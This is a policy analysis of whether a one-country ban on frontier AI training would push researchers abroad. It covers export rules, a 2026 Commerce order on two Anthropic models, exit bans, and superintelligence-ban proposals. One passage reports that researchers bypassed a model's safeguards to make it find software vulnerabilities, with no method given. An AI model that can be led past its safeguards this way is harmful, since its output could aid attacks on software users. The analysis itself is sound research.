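The physics data can be roughly compared with the surveys of young scientists. Non-citizens on temporary visas earned 46 per cent of American science and engineering doctorates in 2020. If they earned the same share in physics, the proportion of all new physicists living abroad rose from about 12 to 20 per cent in a year.

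| People surveyed | What they said | People traced | What they did | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese American faculty, 2021–22 | 61% had thought about leaving | Chinese-origin AI researchers, 2019–2025 | 13% left in six years | about 5 to 1 |
| Postgraduates in *Nature*'s poll, 2025 | 79% were considering leaving | New physics PhDs, class of 2024–25 | about 20% were abroad the next winter | about 4 to 1 |
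| Young biomedical scientists, 2025 | 21 points fewer thought they would stay | New physics PhDs, 2023–24 to 2024–25 | about 8 points more were abroad | about 2.6 to 1 |

The ratios are only rough because the people surveyed and the people traced are different in every row. The gap is narrowest in the last row, where the question was about likelihood and the answer was a change over time. The result also makes sense because new graduates have to find a job somewhere, while professors can consider leaving for years.

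Established scientists have probably left at a much lower rate. In a survey by the news site STAT of 1,000 NIH-funded researchers, 13 per cent said their laboratories had lost researchers to other countries, according to ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank. If a typical laboratory has ten members and each affected laboratory lost one, about 1.3 per cent of the staff went abroad, including some who would have left anyway.

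Far more people leave their jobs than leave the country. Genetic Literacy Project's *10,000 scientists gone* (2026) reports that 10,109 people with doctorates in science and related fields left federal employment in 2025, or 14 per cent of those employed at the end of 2024. The headline calls this a brain drain, but the personnel records behind it do not show where people went next. Many could have retired or joined an American company or university.

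### Posts in Europe and China

European governments responded to the cuts by funding schemes to attract or keep researchers. EU countries offered 101 national and regional schemes, up from 65 in May 2025, with at least €1 billion in funding, according to The Brussels Times' *EU offers 101 funding schemes to attract global research talent*. In November 2026, the European Commission added €210 million to its Marie Skłodowska-Curie grants for mobile researchers, according to Euronews' *La Commission européenne ajoute 210 millions d’euros aux bourses Marie Skłodowska-Curie* (2026). The published numbers of recruits are far smaller.

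| Scheme | Researchers selected |
|---|---|
| Global Minds Initiative, Germany (second half of 2025) | 166 |
| Safe Place for Science, Aix-Marseille University, France | about 60 |
| Choose France for Science | 46, of whom 41 were moving from the US |
| APART-USA, Austria | 25 |
| Vrije Universiteit Brussel, Belgium | 12 |

The French national figures come from Semafor's *EU looks to poach US scientists amid research funding cuts* (2026). The five schemes together selected about 310 people, not all of them from the United States. The 14 per cent loss of federal scientists implies a federal total of about 72,000, so even if every recruit had come from the United States, the recruits would equal 0.4 per cent of that workforce. They would be a much smaller share of all American scientists, including those in universities and companies.

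Demand for these posts has grown faster than supply. Applications to three European Research Council grant programmes from researchers outside Europe and its partner countries rose from 254 to 529. The stem-cell scientists of 2005 rarely emigrated, although they reported plenty of foreign job offers. Many of the scientists who applied in 2025 may have wanted to go but found no post.

Some scientists moved without a special scheme. Megan Peters, a cognitive scientist with a tenured post at the University of California, Irvine, accepted a job at University College London despite a pay cut, according to WVPE's *After Trump's re-election, these U.S. scientists found jobs in the U.K* (2026). She had been considering other jobs before the US science cuts. London offered new sources of funding, and her partner, an aerospace engineer, could find work there.

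CNN found that at least 85 scientists, most of them born in China, had left American posts for Chinese ones. Semafor dates these moves to 2025, while Hvylya's *America's brain drain accelerates as one rival quietly pulls its scientists back* counts them from the start of 2024. Either way, this press count is a small fraction of the 1,490 moves that Xie and colleagues found for 2021 alone, probably because journalists mainly notice well-known people.

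### What applies to AI company staff

The effect of grant cuts on academics is a poor guide to how engineers at AI companies will behave, because those engineers don't depend on grants. In Xie and colleagues' survey, the odds of considering a move abroad were about 1.5 times as high for faculty who had won federal grants as for those who never had. Peters' new funding in London would matter little to an engineer whose employer pays for computing. Most of the European posts are academic, and their budgets would not cover a frontier training run.

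The cuts still resemble a national ban in that both can stop people from doing their chosen work. The researchers whom Jia and colleagues interviewed stayed and changed topics, which somewhat harmed their research. AI engineers with well-paid, permitted work at home could also stay and change topics.

The evidence about young scientists applies better to AI researchers. People finishing a doctorate in machine learning have to choose an employer whether or not there is a ban, and the physics data show that such choices can change within a year. An AI company might therefore lose applicants before it loses many senior staff.

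Fear of investigation could also affect company staff, although they may react differently from academics. A 2025 study by Sim and Hong, cited by Flynn and colleagues, found that US–China tensions led highly skilled Chinese immigrants in American companies to work harder. In academia, by contrast, ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States became 10 per cent more likely to stop publishing altogether. A government that enforced an AI ban by investigating individual engineers, especially Chinese-born ones, would give them a reason to leave that the ban itself did not.

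## Laws that follow the researcher: US chip rules, limits on foreign nationals, and Chinese exit controls

A government that fears losing skills to a rival can regulate skilled workers as well as the laboratories where they work. In October 2022 the United States forbade its citizens, including those living in China, to help make advanced chips there without a licence. In June 2026 it cut off access to two American frontier models for foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company that built them. China has reportedly advised some AI specialists against travel and stopped others from leaving.

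### The October 2022 rule on US persons

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department limited sales of advanced chips and chip-making machines to China. Restrictions on US persons took effect five days later. American law already barred US persons from knowingly helping foreign weapons programmes or military intelligence services. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the department thought this too weak because China's policy of merging civilian and military industry had made it hard for anyone to know what a chip would end up in. The department therefore required US persons to get a licence before supporting production of any chip beyond certain technical thresholds, whatever they believed about its purpose.

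The thresholds covered logic chips made with processes of 14 or 16 nanometres or finer, DRAM of 18 nanometres or finer, and flash memory with at least 128 layers. "Support" included shipping equipment to a Chinese plant that made such chips, arranging the shipment, and servicing machines already there, even if American export law did not otherwise cover them. An American engineer who repaired a Chinese-built machine in such a plant in Wuhan therefore needed a licence.

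Officials would normally refuse permission, and promised to consider applications case by case only if the plant belonged to a company based in the United States or a listed friendly country. The department estimated that the main part of the provision would produce just five extra applications a year, so it evidently expected most people to stop the work rather than apply.

For this rule, anyone in the United States also counted as a US person. The restriction therefore stopped applying to a Dutch engineer who left Arizona for home, but it still applied to an American engineer working in Shanghai. US export law normally treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. The department exempted deemed exports from its new licence requirement for advanced chips, so Chinese engineers at American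 chip designers didn't need a licence on that ground.

### Who stopped work and who stayed

Companies reacted within days. Pan, in *Tech war*, cites a source briefed on the decision who said that Naura, a Beijing maker of chip equipment, had told its American engineers to stop research and development immediately. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for the most advanced chip-printing machines, ordered its staff in the United States to stop serving Chinese customers. TechCentral quotes an internal email that applied the order to US citizens, green-card holders and foreign nationals living there. A second *Tech war* article, by Pan, Cao and Qu, reports that the American supplier Lam Research was also pulling engineers out of Chinese chip plants.

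Yangtze Memory, China's leading maker of flash memory, asked its American employees in core technical posts to leave, according to Fox Business' *Chinese chip maker fires all American workers*. Despite its title, the article does not cover Americans in other jobs.

These companies withdrew people faster than the law required because they did not yet know which plants it covered. ASML described its order as temporary while it determined which plants were affected. In October 2023 the Commerce Department exempted US persons employed by companies based in the United States or in listed friendly countries, so the lasting restrictions fell on Americans who worked for Chinese firms.

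Dozens of American executives and scientists worked with listed Chinese chip companies when the rule appeared, according to the South China Morning Post's *China chip tool firm AMEC says its business operating normal*. It is not publicly known how many of them left, changed jobs or got a licence. The best-documented company is Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC) in Shanghai, which makes machines that etch circuits into silicon. Gerald Yin founded it in 2004 after working at Intel, Lam Research and Applied Materials, and he was an American citizen when the rule came in.

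Soon afterwards, AMEC said its operations were normal, in a social media post rather than a stock exchange filing. In 2024, two other American citizens, Ni Tuqiang and Yang Wei, lost their status as "core technical personnel", reducing that group from nine to seven. Shen reports in *China's top chip equipment maker sees two US executives step aside* that the company cited personal reasons and that both remained employees. Tom's Hardware's *Two execs of China-based chipmaking tools producer resign to meet U.S. requirements* describes the change as a response to the rule, which is plausible but goes beyond what AMEC disclosed.

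Yin kept his post but changed his nationality. AMEC's annual report for 2022 listed him as American, the 2023 report gave no nationality, and the 2024 report listed him as Chinese, according to Yicai Global. The company gave no reason for the change, though many in the industry suspected it was the US-person rule. Yin, who was in his eighties and had run the Shanghai company for two decades, may have had other reasons.

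Caixin Global's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026) reports AMEC's January 2026 announcement that Yin, then 82, would sell shares to pay taxes connected with regaining Chinese citizenship. The United States taxes many wealthy people who renounce citizenship as if they had sold everything they owned. Frontier researchers with company shares worth millions of dollars could face the same tax.

### How far the rule held Chinese firms back

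AMEC grew quickly under the rule, with revenue rising from about 4.7 billion yuan in 2022 to about 9.1 billion in 2024. Much of this growth probably came from the American limits on machine exports, since Chinese plants that could no longer buy some American machines had to look for suppliers at home. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, supplied Huawei with 7-nanometre chips in 2023 despite the controls. The limits on machines and on people began in the same week, so it is not possible to isolate the effect of losing American staff from the record of Chinese firms.

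The rule also came late. Yin had brought his experience to Shanghai 18 years earlier, and by 2022 AMEC had trained its own engineers. A company that lost an American specialist by then lost that person's future work but kept what colleagues had already learned. A similar law passed together with a ban on frontier training could take effect before any researchers moved.

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, an opinion article in Lawfare, argues that three years of chip restrictions narrowed the gap between Chinese and American AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) cite Chinese models, which are now at or near the frontier and increasingly used. But nobody knows how good those models would have been with unlimited chips and unrestricted American help, and Moonshot's forecast of longer gaps between releases suggests that chip shortages do slow Chinese developers.

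### Applying the same rule to AI researchers

If the United States banned frontier training and also forbade US persons to do it abroad, the law would bind American-born researchers most firmly, and few of them show any interest in China. Chinese citizens on temporary visas would stop being US persons once they left. Green-card holders could escape the ban by giving up permanent residence. Naturalised citizens from China would have to choose, as Yin did, between the work and their US citizenship. Renouncing it would bring a tax bill and the risk that they could not easily return to America.

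In the model of departures, such a law would lower *f*, the share of people free to leave, mainly for moves to countries such as Britain and Canada. It would lower *f* much less for China-educated researchers, although it would still apply to any who kept their American citizenship.

Foreign employers would also have to cooperate. Naura and Yangtze Memory themselves removed American staff, probably because they depended on American parts and feared worse sanctions. A Chinese AI company that had already lost access to American chips would have less reason to turn away an American applicant. The US government could still prosecute the applicant, but only if they came within reach of American courts. Many people with family or property in the United States would not risk prosecution.

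### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same frontier model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities.

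On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

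Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirmed that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it complied with the nationality rule by switching off Fable 5 and the other restricted model for all customers worldwide. Lutnick's order did not forbid Americans to use the models or Anthropic to train new ones.

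Anthropic disputed the reason for the order. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, some from competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities. The administration maintained that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The restrictions on staff ended in stages.

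| Date in 2026 | Official step | Position of Anthropic's foreign staff |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence required for any foreign national's access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Needed a licence for both models |
| 26 June | Requirement lifted on Mythos 5 for approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's | Could use Mythos 5 but still needed a licence for Fable 5 |
| 30 June | Order withdrawn for both models | No licence needed |

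Lutnick's announcement of 30 June, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, expressly covered deemed exports. Anthropic restored general access the next day. DW reports that the company had agreed to look for security risks, deal with them, and cooperate with the government.

The order is no longer in force, and no general rule has replaced it. A Biden-era regulation would have put the weights of the most advanced models on the export-control list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the regulation. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres formally rescinded that regulation and removed its control on model weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*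 (2026) does not mention foreign staff in American laboratories.

### Was access by laboratory staff an export?

With this order, the Commerce Department treated access to an AI model as an export for the first time. It cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology and a regulation on foreign military intelligence. The regulation covers only a few countries, including China and Russia, but the order also applied to British and Canadian citizens. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

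In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had not treated remote use of cloud software as an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

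The order had a stronger legal basis for some of Anthropic's own staff than for its customers. A deemed export requires the release of technology or source code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a customer who types a question and reads the answer receives neither. An employee who works directly with the model's weights probably does receive technology, but one who only questions the model through an internal website is in much the same position as a customer. The government withdrew the order after 18 days, leaving this distinction unsettled.

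If the department revived the order in a broader form, foreign engineers who develop or maintain AI systems at American companies might need licences too. Mayer Brown considers this one possible reading, but thinks the department may have been concerned only with the models' ability to attack computer systems. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements again. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, later told Congress that the order had needed no review by other agencies (S&P Global, 2026). A foreign researcher could therefore lose access to the models central to their job at a few hours' notice.

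### How laboratories and staff responded

Anthropic employees were confused and increasingly believed that the administration was singling the company out, according to a New York Times report reposted by longform.social as *Anthropic Employees Accuse Trump Administration of Targeting Them* (2026). Private chat groups filled with messages, and managers had to prepare customers for an interruption. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) notes that many of the employees the order covered were foreign nationals.

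Eighteen days is too short for most people to find a job abroad, so the episode cannot show whether foreign researchers would leave. Anthropic did treat their access as a priority. Its foreign staff were among the first to regain Mythos 5, along with a small group of organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

The number of people the order locked out is uncertain. Graylin and Rosenwasser claim that it excluded most American laboratories' own engineers, because up to 70 per cent of their technical staff are foreign-born. But naturalised citizens are not foreign nationals, and export law does not treat green-card holders as foreign persons. The excluded group was therefore smaller than the foreign-born share, perhaps much smaller at companies with many long-settled immigrants. It would have included most of the recent graduates on student or work visas, who find it easiest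 to move.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also see a gain for foreign competitors. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model and advertised it as free of border restrictions, and a Japanese company promoted its own model similarly. These models must have been in development long before 12 June, so the order can have influenced only their timing and marketing. The order may still have persuaded some foreign customers to avoid American models, which would send money to foreign competitors even if no researcher moved.

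### Travel advice, passports and exit bans in China

The 2012 law on leaving and entering China lets the authorities stop citizens whose departure they think could endanger national security or interests. Officials therefore had broad power to impose exit bans before AI became a strategic industry. Reports since 2025 concern how officials and some employers have dealt with AI specialists.

In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. They worried that travellers might disclose confidential information, or that the United States might detain an executive to gain leverage in negotiations. The report relied on unnamed sources and described guidance, not a formal ban. Weeks later The Information, also citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer,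 was holding some employees' passports. Even if this is accurate, it does not show whether the state ordered it.

The case of Manus suggests that China can still restrict a company's founders after the company moves abroad. Manus, which makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, and that December Meta agreed to buy it. In January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry publicly confirmed that it was examining whether the sale complied with rules on technology exports and foreign investment. The Financial Times later reported, citing unnamed sources, that China had barred two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country during the review.

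The exit-ban rules that InfoCom describes give this practice a more explicit legal basis, but they apply to people who have breached export controls. Travel advice and confiscated passports can also affect researchers who have done nothing wrong.

These measures could make China less attractive to the people it wants back. Some researchers have moved back to the United States after starting a career in China, and anyone planning to do the same now has to consider that they might not be able to. Chinese citizens face this risk more than foreigners do, and so would anyone who gave up American citizenship to work in China.

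There is little sign of a deterrent effect so far. Headhunters moved more AI researchers from America to China in the year to April 2026 than in the year before, although the reports about DeepSeek's passports had appeared by then. Recruits may not have believed that the restrictions would apply to them, or better jobs may have outweighed the risk. China has kept a growing share of its own graduates, but most of that increase came before the first reports of travel advice, so it is not evidence that exit controls work.

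A rival country that restricts exit can keep the researchers it gains. If the United States imposed a ban that pushed 50 Chinese researchers home, then repealed it two years later, some of them might be unable to come back.

### Germany's stem-cell law

Germany's Stem Cell Act of 2002 also applied to scientists working abroad, an effect that legislators later decided to undo. It forbade importing or using human embryonic stem cells without a licence, with a penalty of up to three years in prison. Licences were available only for cell lines that laboratories abroad had created before 1 January 2002.

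German scientists feared that they could break this law without handling any cells in Germany. Under German criminal law, a person in Germany who assists an act abroad can be guilty even if the act is legal there. A biologist in Bonn who advised a British team by email on a newer cell line might therefore have committed an offence. Most German professors are also public officials, who can be criminally liable for what they do on official trips. A guest researcher in a foreign laboratory could also be liable.

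The fear rested on lawyers' interpretations rather than any known conviction, but it still mattered to scientists deciding whether to join international projects. In 2006 the German Research Foundation, the country's main funder of university research, asked parliament to remove the threat of punishment. The Bundestag voted 346 to 228 to do so in April 2008. The amended act applies only to importing stem cells and to using cells that are in Germany. Legislators also moved the cut-off date for imported lines to 1 May 2007.

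The amendment left the stricter Embryo Protection Act of 1990 in place, so scientists working in Germany could still face legal risk if they helped foreign colleagues derive new stem cell lines.

Germany's old stem-cell law discouraged collaboration but gave determined scientists a reason to emigrate. A biologist who resigned from a German university and took a permanent post in Cambridge was no longer a German official and was not helping from German soil, so the work was lawful. But an American chip engineer who moves to Shanghai is still bound by US chip rules. Germany's low share of embryonic stem-cell papers is consistent with a law that cut off joint work as well as domestic research, but it cannot show how much of the loss came from applying the law abroad.

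If a ban on frontier training punished any help to foreign developers, a researcher who reviewed code for a London laboratory might face prosecution at home but not after moving to London. Legislators could avoid creating an incentive to emigrate by exempting ordinary scientific exchange, or by covering citizens abroad as the American chip rule does.

### The right to leave

Unlike the American chip rule, an exit ban interferes with a right that most democracies recognise. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 states that everyone may leave any country, including their own. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights makes this right binding on countries that have ratified it, but allows restrictions that are set out in law and necessary for purposes such as national security or public order.

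In 1999, the UN committee that interprets the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights said that any restriction on leaving a country must be proportionate and the least intrusive way to achieve its purpose. In an example close to the case of AI researchers, it wrote that a state may not stop people from leaving merely because they hold state secrets. The committee's opinions are influential but do not bind courts. The United States ratified the covenant in 1992 on the understanding that American courts could not apply it directly, and China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it.

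American limits on exit controls come mainly from the Supreme Court's decisions on passports. Federal law generally forbids citizens to leave the country without a valid passport, so refusing one can work as an exit ban. The State Department refused a passport to the artist Rockwell Kent, who would not swear whether he had been a Communist. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the court ruled for Kent by five votes to four. It held that the right to travel is part of the liberty that the Fifth Amendment protects, but it decided the case on the narrower ground that Congress had not authorised the secretary of state to refuse passports because of a person's beliefs or associations.

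In *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964), the Supreme Court struck down an act of Congress that denied passports to members of registered Communist organisations, because it applied to every member regardless of how committed they were, where they wanted to go or why. A law refusing passports to everyone who had ever trained a frontier model would be open to the same objection.

In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Supreme Court instead upheld the revocation of a passport, by seven votes to two. Philip Agee, a former CIA officer living in West Germany, had announced a campaign to expose the agency's officers and had revealed the names of many. The State Department revoked his passport under a regulation on activities abroad that seriously damage national security or foreign policy. The court found that Congress had accepted such a power over many years, and that the department had acted because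 of Agee's conduct rather than his beliefs. It also gave travel abroad less protection than travel between American states.

The decisions leave much more room for restrictions on particular people than for a general exit ban. An engineer who had agreed to build a frontier model for the Chinese military would be closer to Agee's position than to Kent's, while one who only had the skills and wanted to live in Paris would have a strong claim to a passport. Courts might defer more to the government if officials presented superintelligence as a grave threat to national security, since both sides in these cases accepted that security could justify some limits.

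Requiring people to report foreign travel raises fewer legal problems than banning it, and Americans with security clearances already have to report theirs. A government also has more freedom to stop a company from moving its models and equipment abroad than to stop the company's employees from leaving the country.

Passport law does little to stop foreign researchers from leaving, because they travel on their own countries' documents, but the United States has stopped foreign scientists from leaving before. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged Communist ties and tried to go home. Officials detained him and then kept him in the Los Angeles area for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. They let him leave in 1955, during talks with China about American prisoners, and he later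 led China's missile programme.

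## Proposals for a one-country halt, and the objection that researchers would leave

US officials held Qian in California because they feared what he could do for China. A one-country halt to superintelligence research raises a similar fear about far more engineers. Several published plans would have one country stop first, and the number of people with a reason to leave would depend largely on how much work the plan forbids.

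### A ban in American law

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence, defined as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. The pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

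The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes a plan in which the United States would stop first while committing to seek international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls that would prevent superintelligence anywhere.

Anyone who tried to "violate or circumvent" the prohibitions could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty". An engineer who resigned and joined a laboratory in London might be circumventing the law, depending on how it was written. American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise.

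The bill's two parts would also affect researchers differently. Someone who expected the pause to last a year could wait at home, but a permanent ban would give nobody a reason to wait. Both chambers' versions were still in committee in November and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Britain has its own bill.

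### ControlAI's distinction

Leahy and Alfour, who warned that American firms might build data centres abroad, still think it is good for a country to ban superintelligence even if no other country does. They argue that nobody could control such a system, so it would threaten the country that built it as much as any enemy. They would restrict its "precursors", such as chips, data centres and current AI systems, only through agreements that take effect once enough countries have joined. Because armies, scientists and businesses already use these precursors, Leahy and Alfour argue that giving them up alone would be "unilateral disarmament".

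Most frontier training falls on the precursor side of this line. A country that followed ControlAI's advice would lose few researchers until a laboratory came close to superintelligence, mainly because most current work would remain legal.

Sanders had earlier proposed the kind of law that ControlAI opposes. His March 2026 bill (U.S. Congress, 2026) would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. It would also restrict exports of key AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, according to the legislative summary site congress.wiki. That provision partly answers the worry about the United Arab Emirates, because a company that moved construction there would still need American chips.

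One of Leahy and Alfour's examples of staff moving abroad is weak. They describe Safe Superintelligence, the company OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started, as Israeli, but it launched with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. More importantly, they list departures to Chinese companies among the harms of *unregulated* development. American laboratories train people in the newest methods every year, and some of those people leave. A ban might push more of them out at first, but it would also stop the laboratories from teaching them newer methods.

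### A treaty as the main step

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted a treaty instead of a national law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Groups of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in monitored facilities.

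The treaty's prohibition threshold is a tenth of the one in the Sanders–Casar bill. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The treaty would forbid another run of that size, but the American pause would allow one twice as large.

The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, and inspectors would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Many more people would lose their usual work than under a limit on training runs alone. But researchers would have few places to continue, because the restrictions would apply in every member country and the coalition would use sanctions and visa bans to put pressure on other countries.

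Scher and colleagues reject a one-country halt as a solution: "If only cautious actors stop, other parties will continue the march toward superintelligence." They estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Even an American–Chinese agreement would probably gain only a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere. Their appendices set out a staged path to the treaty, so early national measures could still be part of their plan.

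### The objection and who makes it

The talent-export objection depends on four claims: researchers want to continue the banned work, a rival wants to hire them, they go, and the rival gains more from them than the world gains from the halt.

Critics of the Sanders–Casar bill usually make a broader complaint than that researchers would leave. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, calls a permanent, unilateral ban "a guarantee of leaving the US behind", though he would accept a temporary pause, even one of several years. Daniel Castro (2026), president of ITIF, thinks a ban would deprive Americans of medical advances, productivity and lower prices. Both complaints would apply even if no researcher emigrated, because Chinese companies would continue while American ones stopped. Leahy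 and Alfour come closest to the talent argument, but they make it against data-centre bans.

### How many would want to continue

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". The signatures are strong evidence that not everyone at these companies wants to go as fast as possible, and some signatories would probably accept permitted work instead of emigrating. In the model of departures, those signatories would lower *w*, the share who want to continue and would not switch.

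But the letter's signatories chose themselves, and an AI company's employees include lawyers, salespeople and engineers who do not work on training runs. The 1,100 signatures can't be used to calculate *w* without knowing how many signatories train frontier models and how many of their colleagues do. Employees who did not sign may have disagreed, feared their employer's reaction or never seen the letter.

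We also can't infer from people's support for a slower pace what they would do if only their own country stopped. An engineer might want every laboratory to slow down together and still conclude, after a national ban, that working in London was better than leaving the field to others. In the surveys about leaving America, many more scientists had considered leaving than left. The letter could instead lead us to underestimate how many would leave, since signing it is much easier than giving up the work.

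Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke for himself, endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, saying that a ban on superintelligence development "would be a positive change for the foreseeable future". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, also backed the bill, the Los Angeles Times reports. Neither seems likely to move abroad to build what he wants to prohibit, but such public supporters are few, and safety staff are probably overrepresented among them.

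If the researchers who leave are mostly those less worried about AI's dangers, even a few of them could make a rival laboratory abroad less cautious. This is an inference about who would choose to leave, and no study has measured it.

### Whether a rival would want them

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page accompanying the 2025 book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disputes the objection's second step. It argues that any country that understood the threat would have no incentive to rush ahead and would want to help enforce a treaty. It notes that even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in breach of international law, has not used them against its enemies.

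The argument depends on governments accepting that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builders. A government that thought it could control the system would see a reason to hurry, and an American ban would not by itself change its mind. North Korea also succeeded in building nuclear weapons, while the proposed treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence from being built at all. Chinese companies and local governments are currently paying to attract AI researchers, so there is demand for researchers who leave the United States, though it might later disappear.

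### Why companies probably could not move

Redwood Research, a Californian group that studies how to control advanced AI, has examined in *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* whether a whole company could leave to escape the American government's control, for example because of strict regulation. To become independent, the company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, and the president could block most of these moves without asking Congress.

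US export law covers AI chips, and the president can change which items need a licence. Moving a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if the owner stays the same. Smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time, whereas a frontier company would need to move millions. Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which supply most of the computing power, have almost all their AI data centres in the United States. A company that left its chips behind would struggle to replace them, because US officials could threaten to cut manufacturers off from American equipment and software.

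To keep money and model weights from leaving the country, Redwood Research relies mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Once the president declares an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the act lets him block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. He could freeze a departing company's funds and forbid the transfer of its weights. International banks that do business in America would probably refuse to deal with the company.

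The weights are the least certain part, because the act exempts "information or informational materials" and a company could argue that a file of numbers qualifies. There is no longer a general export control on weights, but the June order against Anthropic suggests that officials could try to control one company's weights very quickly, even if a court later disagreed.

A national ban on frontier training would strengthen the argument in one respect, because it would close American data centres to companies that moved abroad. A commenter on the post had suggested that a company could move to Europe and keep using them.

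A ban weakens the argument in another respect. Redwood Research expects the president to block a departure because it would destroy America's lead in AI. But if Congress banned frontier training at home, a president who disliked the ban might rather have an American company train in Britain than have only China at the frontier. Export controls and emergency powers are discretionary, so he could choose not to use them. A ban that expressly covered companies' foreign operations would leave him less discretion.

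### Why staff probably could

Redwood Research concedes that its measures "probably don't prevent individuals leaving with their private money", but adds that what those people remember is "probably insufficient" to compete with other American companies. After a national ban, though, no American company would be training frontier models, so researchers who left would only have to help a foreign laboratory that was already close behind, such as Moonshot. Their expertise could be enough for that even if it was too little to compete with Google.

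Commenters on the post pointed out that foreign firms already employ people from American laboratories. Former Meta and Google DeepMind staff founded the French company Mistral and hold many of its jobs, and the US government has not objected. The reply was that staff can leave but cannot take intellectual property, money or enough chips with them, and that a mass departure would provoke a stronger reaction than the small number of moves to Mistral.

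Mistral's founding is better evidence that companies lose know-how than that researchers emigrate. All three founders had worked in the Paris offices of Meta or Google DeepMind, so they changed employer without changing city, as the Zurich recruits did. A ban on frontier work by American companies anywhere in the world would also stop that work for their staff in Paris, London and Zurich, who could then join a local competitor without moving or getting a visa.

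Funding would limit how many people such competitors could hire. One commenter cited figures from Crunchbase, a business database, that put venture capital investment in 2025 at $340 billion in the United States and $58 billion in Europe. Some American investors would probably follow a promising team abroad, unless the government stopped them.

### What the rival would gain and the world would be spared

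Starting from the six months that Scher and colleagues estimate, suppose a Chinese laboratory with 1,000 researchers needs that long to reach the level at which the Americans stopped, and 100 researchers join it from America. In Whitfill and Wu's model, with equal weights on compute and labour and the higher estimate of how easily one replaces the other, 10 per cent more researchers means about 5 per cent more research effort. If progress is proportional to effort, the laboratory catches up about nine days earlier.

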